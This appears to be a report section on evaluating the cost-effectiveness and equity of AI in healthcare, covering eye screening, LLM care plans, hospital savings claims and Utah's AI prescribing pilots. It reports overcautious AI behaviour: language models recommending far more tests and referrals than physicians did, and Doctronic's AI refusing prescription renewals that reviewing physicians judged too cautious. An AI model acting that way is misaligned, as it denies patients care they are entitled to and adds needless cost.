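The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is (C₁ − C₀) / (E₁ − E₀), where C₁ and E₁ are the average cost and health effect per person with the AI-enabled pathway, and C₀ and E₀ are those of the comparator pathway. If the AI-enabled pathway costs $300 more per person and adds 0.01 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the ICER is $30,000 per QALY. A health system can compare that with the most it is willing to pay for a QALY.

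A negative ICER is ambiguous. A pathway that costs $300 less and adds 0.01 QALYs has an ICER of −$30,000, and so does one that costs $300 more and loses 0.01 QALYs. Evaluators should therefore always report the differences in cost and health as well as the ratio.

The values given to each state of health also need checking. None of the 18 eye-screening evaluations used a standardised method to measure these values; they took them from various earlier sources, often without clear evidence that people in the country concerned would value those states the same way.

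### How many years to cover

Seven of the 18 evaluations covered less than two years, and ten covered at least 20 years. A one-year evaluation of eye screening includes nearly all of the setup cost but almost none of the sight saved. It can also miss expensive treatment for advanced disease. In an Australian model, AI screening cost A$12.20 per person, while one injection into the eye cost at least A$256 and surgery to remove the gel inside the eye cost at least A$1,592.

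Longer forecasts depend more on assumptions. The same Australian model covered 40 years and took its rates of disease progression partly from Hong Kong, the United States and the UK. The cost of screening software is also hard to predict ten years ahead, let alone 40.

Economists usually give less weight to later costs and benefits, a practice called discounting. At 3% a year, a QALY gained in ten years counts as 0.74 of a QALY today. Discounting tends to make screening look like worse value for money, because the health system pays for it now and patients benefit years later.

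### What one more attendance costs

Suppose an AI-enabled pathway costs $5 more per person screened than the standard one. Of every 1,000 people screened, 100 have referable disease, and both pathways detect all of them. If attendance at the eye clinic rises from 18.2% to 35.9%, as in the Tanzanian trial, 17.7 more people with disease see a specialist. Screening the 1,000 people costs $5,000 more, so each additional attendance costs about $282.

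If only 5% of people have referable disease, the same $5,000 produces 8.85 additional attendances, at about $565 each. The cost per additional attendance also depends on the size of the gain. The Tanzanian results are compatible with a gain of about 10 to 25 percentage points, which at 10% prevalence means a cost of $500 to $200.

These figures cover only screening. To estimate the cost per QALY, suppose that a specialist visit costs $100, a third of the additional attenders need treatment costing $1,500, and each person treated gains 0.2 QALYs:

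| Per 1,000 people screened | 10% have disease | 5% have disease |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of screening | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Extra specialist visits | $1,770 | $885 |
| Extra treatment | $8,850 | $4,425 |
| Total extra cost | $15,620 | $10,310 |
| QALYs gained | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| Cost per QALY | about $13,200 | about $17,500 |

Halving the prevalence doubles the screening cost per attendance but raises the cost per QALY by only about a third, because the health system also pays for fewer visits and treatments. False positives raise the cost per QALY slightly further. At 91% specificity and 10% prevalence, each pathway would refer 81 people without the disease. If their attendance also rose by 17.7 percentage points, they would make about 14 more visits, bringing the cost per QALY to about $14,500.

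The result also depends on what AI is compared with. Suppose the clinic could keep the standard pathway and phone patients who need a specialist, and that this cost $1,000 per 1,000 people screened and raised attendance by 10 percentage points. Each additional attendance would cost $100. Choosing AI instead of the phone calls would cost another $4,000 for 7.7 more attendances, or about $519 each. Comparing AI only with the unimproved standard pathway would leave out this cheaper option.

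Budget impact is the total change in a payer's spending over the next few years. If the region screened 200,000 people a year at 10% prevalence, the AI-enabled pathway would add about $3.1 million a year, only $1 million of it for screening. The region would also have to treat about 1,180 more people. It may lack the money or the eye surgeons to do this, even if the cost per QALY is low.

### What the eye-screening models assume about follow-up

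Only 2 of the 18 evaluations in the review allowed attendance to differ between AI and human screening. Seven assumed that it was the same, and nine left it out. (The review's text lists eight in the last group, but its summary table shows that a Singaporean study did not discuss follow-up either.)

The assumption can reverse the conclusion. Using the same invented costs as before, with 10% prevalence:

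| Attendance without AI | Attendance with AI | Basis | Extra cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.2% | 18.2% | Assumed equal | $5,000 | 0 | No gain at any price |
| 39.6% | 51.5% | Rwandan trial | $12,140 | 0.79 | about $15,300 |
| 18.2% | 35.9% | Tanzanian trial | $15,620 | 1.18 | about $13,200 |
| 11.5% | 54.9% | US model of low-income patients | $31,040 | 2.89 | about $10,700 |

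An evaluator who assumed equal attendance would advise the health system against buying software that might be good value. The same assumption can also lead an evaluator to predict a saving when spending would rise. If AI screening were $5 cheaper per person instead of $5 more expensive, a model that assumed equal attendance would show a saving of $5,000. With the Tanzanian attendance rates, total spending would rise by $5,620, because more people would get visits and treatment. That would still be good value, at about $4,800 per QALY, but a finance director who had relied on the predicted saving would have budgeted too little.

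The two models that did include a difference, both American, probably use one that is too large for programmes that already screen. Their figures come from the St Louis study and so include the effect of introducing screening at the clinic, which could also be done with human graders.

Assumptions about accuracy also matter. In a model of screening in Shanghai, AI was not cost-effective compared with human graders working remotely. The AI cost $9.60 per person and the graders $10.10, but the researchers assumed that the graders never made a mistake, while the AI detected 80.5% of cases. They partly tested the assumption about the graders by varying it.

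Less accurate software can be better value for money. Wang and colleagues modelled 1,100 combinations of sensitivity and specificity for China. The most accurate algorithm had a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 87.7%, while the best-value one had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 80.3%. If 100 of 1,000 people had the disease, the best-value algorithm would find about four more of them and wrongly flag about 67 more healthy people. This is worthwhile only if extra visits cost little compared with missed disease. The best-value combination had lower sensitivity and higher specificity in rural areas than in cities.

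Thirteen of the 18 evaluations favoured AI, but about a third of the 18 disclosed financial ties to AI companies. Most of the evaluations also relied on accuracy figures from laboratory tests and gave too little attention to photographs that software cannot grade.

### What CHEERS-AI adds

Readers can spot assumptions like these only if researchers report them. CHEERS, the general checklist for economic evaluations, had 24 items in 2013 and 28 after a 2022 revision, according to Sagoo and Richardson's *Reporting standards for economic evaluations of artificial intelligence interventions* (2024). The checklist already covers the perspective, time horizon, discount rate and alternatives.

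Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024), in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence*, extended it to 38 items by adding ten new ones and expanding eight of the old ones. They drew up candidate items from 41 published evaluations and refined them in three rounds of surveys, beginning with 58 experts. Researchers who follow CHEERS-AI must state:

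- which version of the software they evaluated, and whether it keeps learning
- who uses it, what else it needs in order to work, and how it should improve on standard care
- whether it dictates a decision or leaves the choice to the user
- whether the benefits they measured were health, diagnoses or changes in process
- what they assumed about benefits and harms, and how plausible those assumptions are.

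Under the last item, anyone who assumed equal attendance in a model would have to defend that assumption. Elvidge and colleagues tried the checklist on nine published evaluations and found five items that none of them reported adequately. None of the 18 eye-screening evaluations mentioned CHEERS-AI, though most came out before it existed. Only seven reported using the general checklist.

### Tests and referrals that AI recommends

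Most economic models of AI assume a fixed task, such as grading a photograph. A language model that suggests a whole care plan can change how much care patients receive. Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues measured the cost of such plans in a study published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026. They gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits and compared each system's plans with those the treating physicians had documented, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026).

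TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) gives the averages for the 20 general-purpose models, at 2026 Medicare prices:

| Per visit | Physicians | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 |
| Tests and referrals together | $97 | $314 |

The AI plans cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' plans, and the averages for individual systems ranged from $209 to $599. Extra tests account for $105 of the $217 difference, and extra referrals for the rest. Physicians ordered no tests in 66.5% of visits, and the AI systems ordered tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, often a standard panel of blood tests. Systems built for medicine were no more economical than general chatbots. Telling a system to be careful with money reduced the cost difference but did not eliminate it.

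These are the costs of recommendations, which clinicians may ignore. In the Kenyan clinics where the model cost half a cent per visit, its advice had no visible effect on the clinician's decision in 62% of visits. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, by contrast, health workers at two Nigerian clinics changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients after feedback from a language model. If US physicians accepted a fifth of the extra tests and referrals, measured by cost, costs would rise by about $43 a visit. Measuring the actual increase would require a trial that records what physicians order.

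Higher-cost care can still be good value. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out. An extra blood test could be worth its cost if it finds untreated diabetes, but a slightly abnormal result in a healthy person could lead to more tests with no benefit. The study priced only the care recommended at a single visit, so it left out later savings and costs. The physicians also had the advantage of having seen the patients, and their notes may not mention every test they ordered.

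*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that most language models in its benchmark escalated care unnecessarily more often than physicians did. But this result may depend on the cases. Medical Economics describes a test on 56 difficult cases in which Microsoft's diagnostic system cost 19.1% less per case than physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Every patient in such difficult cases needs investigation, so choosing tests better can save money. In ordinary practice, the cheapest correct decision is often to order nothing, and the *NEJM AI* study found that AI systems were bad at making that decision.

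### Checking a claim of savings

Hospitals also hear that AI will cut their costs. *Sepsis AI cuts hospital costs and ICU stays* (2026), Yesil Science's blog summary of a study, reports savings in the millions from sepsis prediction. Such a claim is a reason to check what the study compared costs against, because ordinary accounting can show savings that never happened.

Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients a year, and their care costs $30,000 each. A new alert leads staff to diagnose 50 more patients with milder sepsis, who were already in the hospital and cost $10,000 each. The average cost of a sepsis patient falls from $30,000 to about $23,300. Multiplying the difference by 150 patients gives an apparent saving of $1 million, but the hospital is spending as much as before.

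Shorter stays cause a similar problem. If a day in intensive care costs $5,000 on average, 200 fewer days appear to save $1 million. But most of that $5,000 pays for staff and equipment that the hospital keeps. If drugs and supplies make up $1,000 of it, the hospital saves only $200,000, unless it closes beds or uses them for other patients.

A more reliable test would compare total spending on everyone admitted to units with and without the alert, as the CONCERN trial did for deaths. The total should include the licence fee and the cost of the time staff spend on false alarms.

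### When one party's gain is another's cost

Ambient scribes are AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Jain and colleagues point out that a clinic pays for each user but cannot bill anyone for using the tool. The clinic therefore has to justify the expense through less burnout, lower staff turnover, more patients per day, or notes that support higher bills.

An invented example shows who gains and loses. A tool costs $3,000 a year per doctor and saves 15 minutes on each of 220 working days. The doctor sees 3,000 patients a year, and fuller notes raise the average bill by $4:

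| Party | Change per doctor per year |
|---|---|
| Clinic | Gains $9,000 ($12,000 in higher bills minus $3,000 for the tool) |
| Insurers | Pay $10,000 more |
| Patients | Pay $2,000 more |
| Supplier | Receives $3,000, before its own costs |
| Doctor | Saves 55 hours |

The clinic's accounts show a return of four dollars for every dollar spent. From society's perspective, the $12,000 is only a transfer from insurers and patients to the clinic. The benefit to society is the 55 hours saved, and the cost is the resources used to make and run the tool. If doctors use the time to go home earlier, the benefit is their well-being. If they see more patients instead, the evaluation should count those patients' care and its cost.

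To measure the time saved, researchers could randomise doctors to work with or without the tool and record their whole working day, including evenings, because time spent typing can fall while time spent correcting drafts rises.

Higher bills are harder to interpret. Doctors may previously have left some of their work out of their notes, in which case the new bills are accurate. The tool may also encourage codes for more serious illness than the patient has (upcoding). Independent coders could settle this by listening to a random sample of consultations, without knowing which doctors had the tool, and comparing the codes they would assign with those the clinic billed.

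### Payment per use and payment per outcome

How a supplier earns money affects what it has reason to measure. Jain and colleagues divide health AI pricing into use-based and performance-based models. Their paper is a commentary, not a study, and one of its two lead authors works for a venture capital firm, but readers can easily check the incentives it describes against a contract.

A supplier paid per use needs an accurate count of uses. For example, a company that charges $31 for each eye screening receives $31,000 for 1,000 people whether 18 or 36 of those with disease see a specialist afterwards, so it has little financial reason to find out how many do. It also earns more by screening people more often than they need, while a clinic with a fixed budget may limit use arbitrarily.

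Payment per outcome gives the supplier a reason to care about results, but the contract has to define which results count, and these need not be clinical. For example, the supplier of a tool that suggests billing codes may receive a share of the extra revenue, which rewards upcoding. Jain and colleagues also cite allegations that insurers used screening tests to add diagnoses to patients' records without providing any further care. A report they cite describes an algorithm that was sold with the promise of saving $3 for every $1 spent and that users could adjust to deny more claims.

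Even a sensible outcome measure needs a comparison group. Suppose a supplier of heart failure software receives 20% of the savings from fewer readmissions, and each readmission costs $15,000. Among 1,000 patients, the readmission rate falls from 25% to 22%, which is 30 fewer readmissions than the previous year. That saves $450,000, and the supplier gets $90,000. But if the rate at similar hospitals without the software fell from 25% to 23%, the software prevented only about 10 of those 30 readmissions. The saving is then $150,000, and the fee should be $30,000.

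The contract should therefore specify a control group and require someone other than the supplier to measure the results. The results should cover all eligible patients, so that the supplier can't improve its figures by leaving out the sickest. The contract should also require tracking of deaths and emergency visits, because a hospital can reduce readmissions by turning away people who need a bed.

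## Measuring access and who benefits

An AI service can improve average results and be good value for money without reaching the people who had the least care to begin with. To check for this, an evaluator has to measure access, meaning whether people who need the care can get it, and compare it across patient groups.

### The parts of access

A service can succeed at one part of access and fail at the next. For eye screening in primary care, the parts might look like this:

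| Part of access | Measure | Who is likely to lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Being offered the service | Share of eligible people whose clinic has the AI and invites them | Patients of small or poor clinics; people with no regular clinic |
| Reaching it | Share of those invited who come, and their travel time | People who live far away or cannot easily travel |
| Affording it | Fees, travel and lost pay, as a share of income | Uninsured and low-paid people |
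| Being served adequately | Share screened who get a usable result and understand it | People with cataracts, people who cannot sit at the camera, speakers of other languages |
| Getting treatment afterwards | Share of those who need treatment who start it in time | People whom few specialists near them will accept |

Evaluators need to break down each measure by income, ethnicity, language, disability and distance from the clinic. Medical records often lack good data on income and disability, so evaluators may have to use a neighbourhood deprivation score in place of income and ask patients about disability.

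Clinics can't offer an AI service if they can't afford the equipment it needs. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that screening software met its accuracy targets with a cheaper handheld camera in 626 people, nearly half of them Hispanic. This removes one obstacle, but only counting the clinics that buy the camera would show whether more patients get screened.

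Patients' own costs matter too. AI screening in one deployment cut the cost per diagnosed case by about 52%, largely through lower indirect costs for patients and caregivers, according to *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026).

A positive result helps patients less if they can't get an appointment. *Social Determinants of Health and Impact on Screening, Prevalence, and Management* cites a study in which patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, had less success getting eye appointments than privately insured patients. In rural Maryland and Michigan, Medicaid patients also had to travel long distances for eye care.

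### Absolute and relative gaps

Suppose a new service raises screening completion from 50% to 80% in a richer group and from 30% to 50% in a poorer one:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Richer group completes | 50% | 80% |
| Poorer group completes | 30% | 50% |
| Absolute gap | 20 points | 30 points |
| Ratio of completion, poorer to richer | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Ratio of non-completion, poorer to richer | 1.4 | 2.5 |

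The absolute gap has grown, with the poorer group now completing 300 fewer screenings per 1,000 people than the richer group, up from 200. The ratio of the two groups' completion rates has improved slightly, because the poorer group's rate started lower and grew proportionally faster. An evaluator could therefore call the service a success for equity by reporting only this ratio, or a failure by reporting only the absolute gap. The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts completed or missed screenings. People in the poorer group used to be 1.4 times as likely as those in the richer group to miss screening, and are now 2.5 times as likely.

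Evaluators should therefore choose their measures in advance and publish each group's rates alongside both kinds of gap. The rates also show that both groups are better off here, which neither gap shows. A gap can also close because the richer group's care gets worse.

Groups screened at equal rates may still be harmed unequally if disease is more common in one of them. Diaz, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*, cite estimates that 8.7% of Black Americans with diabetes have sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 3.6% of White Americans with diabetes. If half of each group is screened and disease is equally common in the screened and unscreened halves, screening misses about 44 cases of sight-threatening disease per 1,000 Black patients with diabetes and 18 per 1,000 White patients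 with diabetes.

Researchers also need to separate who attends from who benefits. In the Rwandan trial of immediate results, Ansari and colleagues report that older, male and rural patients were more likely to attend the eye clinic, but this doesn't show that AI helped them more. To test that, researchers would have to compare the gain from an immediate result between rural and urban patients, which takes a much larger trial.

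### Comparing clinics at Johns Hopkins

Johns Hopkins Medicine began installing IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared clinics that had the software by 2021 with clinics that never got it. The study included every adult with diabetes managed at these clinics, more than 17,000 each year. The share who had their annual eye test rose from 46.1% to 54.5% at the AI clinics and stayed at about 40% at the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the increase was 7.6 percentage points larger at the AI clinics (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1).

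| Share who had an eye test | AI clinics, 2019 | AI clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Medicaid | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| Commercial and other insurance | 43.1% | 52.5% | 35.5% | 37.0% |
| Prefers English | 46.1% | 54.7% | 40.6% | 40.3% |
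| Prefers another language | 45.5% | 47.7% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

At the AI clinics, the gap between Medicaid and commercially insured patients narrowed from 12.9 to 8.7 percentage points, and the ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.83, so the result is encouraging on either measure. The language gap widened from 0.6 to 7.0 points. Only about 120 patients a year at those clinics preferred another language, so the increase could be due to chance, but a health system should want to know whether these patients had an interpreter when they received their results.

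Huang and colleagues emphasise that the gap between Asian and Black patients shrank from 15.6 to 3.5 points, but the AI clinics had only about 200 Asian patients. Black and White patients had no gap in 2019 for the software to close. After the clinics adopted it, Black patients led White patients by 6 points, which may be a good thing given Black patients' higher rate of serious disease.

The researchers also tracked the largest gap in each category. In 2019, the largest racial gap was between groups of 25 and 15 people. A gap chosen because it is the largest will usually be smaller when measured again, even if nothing has changed.

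The researchers' choice of measures could also bias the overall result. An AI examination counted as an eye test, so a clinic could raise its testing rate without more patients seeing a specialist. The only other test that counted was a dilated examination by an ophthalmologist. Taken literally, that excludes examinations by optometrists, so a patient who switched from an optometrist to the AI would look newly screened.

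The AI clinics were also not chosen at random. Their patients were poorer, with an average income of $63,400 in 2019 compared with $90,200 at the other clinics, yet more of them were already getting eye tests. Perhaps the AI clinics were working harder on diabetes care and would have improved anyway. The researchers had data from only one year before the launch, so they couldn't check whether the two groups of clinics had been following the same trend. The other clinics' patients also changed, with the number from the most deprived areas falling from 2,396 to 1,376. Statistical weighting can correct for measured changes like this, but not for unmeasured differences such as how motivated the staff were.

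### Why studying people who attended can mislead

A second Johns Hopkins study, published in April 2026, looked at the next step in care. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, the researchers identified 3,745 adults with diabetes who had visited its eye institute between August 2020 and September 2022. Primary care doctors had referred 3,352 of them in the usual way, and the other 393 came through AI screening.

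| | AI screening | Doctor's referral |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 64.9% | 44.4% |
| Medicaid | 0.8% | 0.6% |

These figures make sense only as the make-up of each group, although Johns Hopkins Medicine describes them as chances of getting a referral. If they were chances, fewer than 1 in 100 Medicaid patients would get a referral by either route. The Ophthalmologist reports that the researchers matched patients on demographic and clinical characteristics and found that those screened with AI were more likely to see a specialist, particularly if they were African American. Medicaid coverage made no difference to attendance.

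Johns Hopkins Medicine's account implies that everyone in the study attended. If so, the study can't be used to calculate an attendance rate, because it leaves out those who stayed away. The difference between 64.9% and 44.4% could then arise with no change in anyone's behaviour. In 2021, 47.5% of patients at the AI clinics were Black. If Black patients there were twice as likely as others to test positive, they would make up 64% of positive results. They would also make up 64% of the AI group at the eye institute if Black patients and others attended at the same rate.

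The Medicaid result is based on about three people in the AI group. In the earlier study, 5.9% of patients at AI clinics had Medicaid, so there should have been about 23 if they attended at the same rate as other patients. Some may have gone to other eye clinics, or the two studies may have classified insurance differently. But if Medicaid patients got positive results and then didn't reach a specialist, a study of people who reached one would miss them. A better study would start with everyone who had a positive or unusable result and measure how many saw any specialist, by race and insurance.

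### A randomised trial in safety-net clinics

Federally qualified health centres are US community clinics that serve many uninsured and low-income patients, and fewer than a third have eye care on site. Diaz and colleagues designed DRES-POCAI, a trial at two such clinics in San Diego. The trial randomises individual patients, so the choice of clinic can't create a difference between groups.

In the AI group, EyeArt, another autonomous screening system, reads photographs of patients' eyes before a medical appointment. The comparison group gets a referral to an eye care provider. UC San Diego's *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence* notes that those appointments are usually at a different clinic on another day. Both groups get education about eye health and help with booking. The main outcome is whether patients complete screening within 90 days, and secondary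 outcomes include referrals and diagnoses.

The researchers planned to enrol 848 people, enough to detect a rise in completion from 59% to 69%. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's listing shows the trial as active but no longer recruiting. Tundra Space's *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence* lists an enrolment of 548 and a completion date of 30 April 2026. No results appear to be public yet.

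With the smaller enrolment, the chance of detecting a 10-point difference would fall from 80% to between 60% and 70%. But the actual difference is likely to be much larger, because staff screen the AI group during the enrolment visit while the others have to make another trip, as in the ACCESS trial in young people. The more useful result from San Diego will be how many people with disease reach a specialist, but the trial may be too small to determine that.

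The study also excludes some of the people with the worst access. Participants must have a medical visit scheduled, read English or Spanish, and be able to consent for themselves. People with persistent visual impairment can't take part, in line with the software's authorised use. Diaz and colleagues warn that the help with booking may make the results better than ordinary clinics would achieve.

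A larger trial began in February 2026. Syfrah lists a target of 1,700 patients with diabetes at four primary care clinics, and the trial will test both screening and follow-up eye care.

### Does screening out healthy patients help others?

AI might also improve access for people it never examines, by reducing the time specialists spend on healthy eyes. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested this at a crowded eye clinic in Bangladesh with three specialists and no appointment system. Patients with diabetes but no eye symptoms or known diabetic eye disease had an AI examination on each of 105 clinic days. On days randomly assigned to the AI group, those with a negative result could go home without seeing a specialist, while on the other days all of these patients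 waited to see one.

The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetes patients per specialist hour on AI days and 1.14 on the others, a gain of 40%. The trial's patient counts show where that gain came from:

| Patients per 100 specialist hours | AI days | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the AI alone | 43 | 0 |
| Examined by AI, then seen by a specialist | 21 | 61 |
| Other diabetes patients seen by a specialist | 91 | 51 |
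| Patients without diabetes seen by a specialist | 239 | 218 |

Specialists saw 112 diabetes patients per 100 hours on days with and without the AI, so the 40% gain came entirely from patients the AI cleared. Specialists also saw about 10% more patients without diabetes on AI days. The main change was that diabetes patients who weren't eligible for the AI, such as those with symptoms or known disease, took the places of patients with healthy eyes. This is good evidence that AI can free specialist time for people more likely to need it.

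The trial is weaker evidence that those people were better off. The clinic scheduled about 0.6 treatments for diabetic eye disease a day on AI days and 0.7 on other days, which is not a clear difference. If that count covers only the trial's participants, it leaves out any treatment for the patients who took their places. The AI had a sensitivity of about 94% against human graders, so roughly 6 in every 100 people with disease would go home without seeing a specialist.

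The result depends on the clinic having a long queue. In a clinic with appointments, the time saved would help other patients only if managers used it to offer more appointments. Even in Bangladesh, the extra places went to people who had already reached the clinic. To find out whether AI widened access, the researchers would need to compare the income, sex and travel distance of the additional patients with those of people in the area who need eye care.

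### Must a trial secure treatment?

Screening people who can't get treatment raises an ethical question as well as a practical one. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked 14 US experts about the ethics of a trial of AI eye screening in young people with diabetes. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers repeated surveys and then discusses where it agrees.

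One panellist thought it debatable whether researchers may simply watch how many children with a positive result see an ophthalmologist. The alternative is to make appointments for those who don't go within a reasonable time. Doing this immediately protects patients, but researchers then can't measure how many would have attended in ordinary care, where nobody contacts them. A trial could do both by recording attendance after a set period, say 60 days, and then contacting everyone who hasn't attended. Patients with urgent disease should get help at once, and researchers can report them separately.

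Panellists also disagreed about screening people who cannot get treatment. Some thought it could waste money that could have paid for care, and one pointed to melanoma, where finding more cases had not improved long-term outcomes. Others argued that nobody can see disparities in treatment without diagnosing people first. One worried that requiring treatment to be available before screening could become a reason not to screen uninsured people.

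The panel recommended that trials assess whether patients can get follow-up care, but not that trials be required to provide it. Panellists noted that trials are not generally expected to fix gaps in a health system. Sullivan proposed a stricter rule, under which sites must document their referral capacity before enrolling anyone. That rule seems better when a trial will find disease that threatens sight within months, since sites can find out with a few phone calls whether the local eye clinic has room.

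### A lower tier of care, or care where there was none?

Several panellists feared that cheap AI would create separate tiers of care, with specialists for richer patients and software for everyone else. They worried less about this with the eye-screening tool, which they understood to be more accurate than clinicians at detecting retinopathy, though a full examination can find other diseases. Several also thought the savings could pay for more treatment for underserved patients.

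Whether AI lowers anyone's standard of care depends on what it replaces, and an evaluator can measure that. Here is an invented example for 1,000 low-income patients:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist examination | 300 | 150 |
| AI photograph only | 0 | 600 |
| Neither | 700 | 250 |

The number of people with no examination falls by 450, but 150 fewer people see a specialist. A single rate of "patients screened" would rise from 30% to 75% without showing that loss. Huang and colleagues' main measure has this weakness because it combines AI and specialist examinations. If richer patients in the same system kept their specialist examinations, the fear of tiered care would be justified, even though most low-income patients gained something. The evaluator should also check whether people with a positive AI result get a specialist appointment as quickly as anyone else.

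The panel was small and entirely American, and only ten members rated the statements in the second survey. Michael Abràmoff, who is an investor and director at the company that makes IDx-DR, co-authored the Delphi paper, both Johns Hopkins studies and the Bangladesh trial. The panel's recommendations are still demanding, because researchers would have to plan comparisons between patient groups in advance and define how large a difference in performance would make them change the tool or not deploy it.

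### Recording access in Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a limited time so that companies can try new services under supervision. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes the company's proposal, which cites a shortage of primary care doctors in all or part of every Utah county except five.

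To renew a prescription, a patient creates an online account, proves their identity, and uploads a photograph of the old label or bottle. The AI then asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. Patients pay only $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, but these steps could exclude people without a smartphone, a good connection or accepted identification. People who never had a doctor to write the first prescription can't use the service.

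The early results cover the AI's decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious, or about 9% of all requests. The sample was small, and the company's own physicians reviewed the decisions. Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April 2026, and the office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

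The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* has benchmarks for approvals, agreement with physicians, technical success, requests for a human, satisfaction and speed, but no targets for different patient groups. It describes plans to measure public health outcomes later, including effects on specific patient groups. After about three months of use, the office had only anecdotes of benefit, such as round-the-clock availability and help in several languages.

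Approval rates would not reveal a gap that opens before the AI makes its decision. Suppose 1,000 people in a city and 1,000 in a rural area have run out of refills:

| | City | Rural area |
|---|---|---|
| Out of refills | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Start a request | 200 | 100 |
| Pass the identity and prescription checks | 180 | 60 |
| AI renews the prescription | 130 | 43 |

The AI approves 72% of completed requests in both places, yet three times as many people in the city get a renewal. An access evaluation would therefore have to record the county, income, language and any disability of everyone who starts a request, and where people drop out. It would also need pharmacy data to show whether patients collected the medicine and kept taking it, and an estimate of how many people run out of refills and never try the service.

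The other pilots need the same records, adapted to who can use them. Nolla Health's software can diagnose acne and prescribe creams for it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists people who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne as excluded. These limits are sensible for safety, but they exclude teenagers, who are among the people most likely to have acne. Patients in any pilot can ask for a free consultation with a human doctor at any time. If many do, evaluators should count those consultations as part of the service, because they may explain some of its benefit.

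Utah could measure how its AI prescription renewal service affects access without refusing anyone care. Pharmacies could text a random half of patients who have run out of refills to tell them about the service, and leave the other half to find it or call their doctor as usual. Researchers could then compare how many days each group goes without medicine over the next six months, with separate results for rural and low-income patients, to see whether telling people about the service helps and whom it helps. The study should also track blood pressure checks and doctor's visits, since a patient who renews a prescription online may skip an appointment at which a doctor would have changed the prescription.
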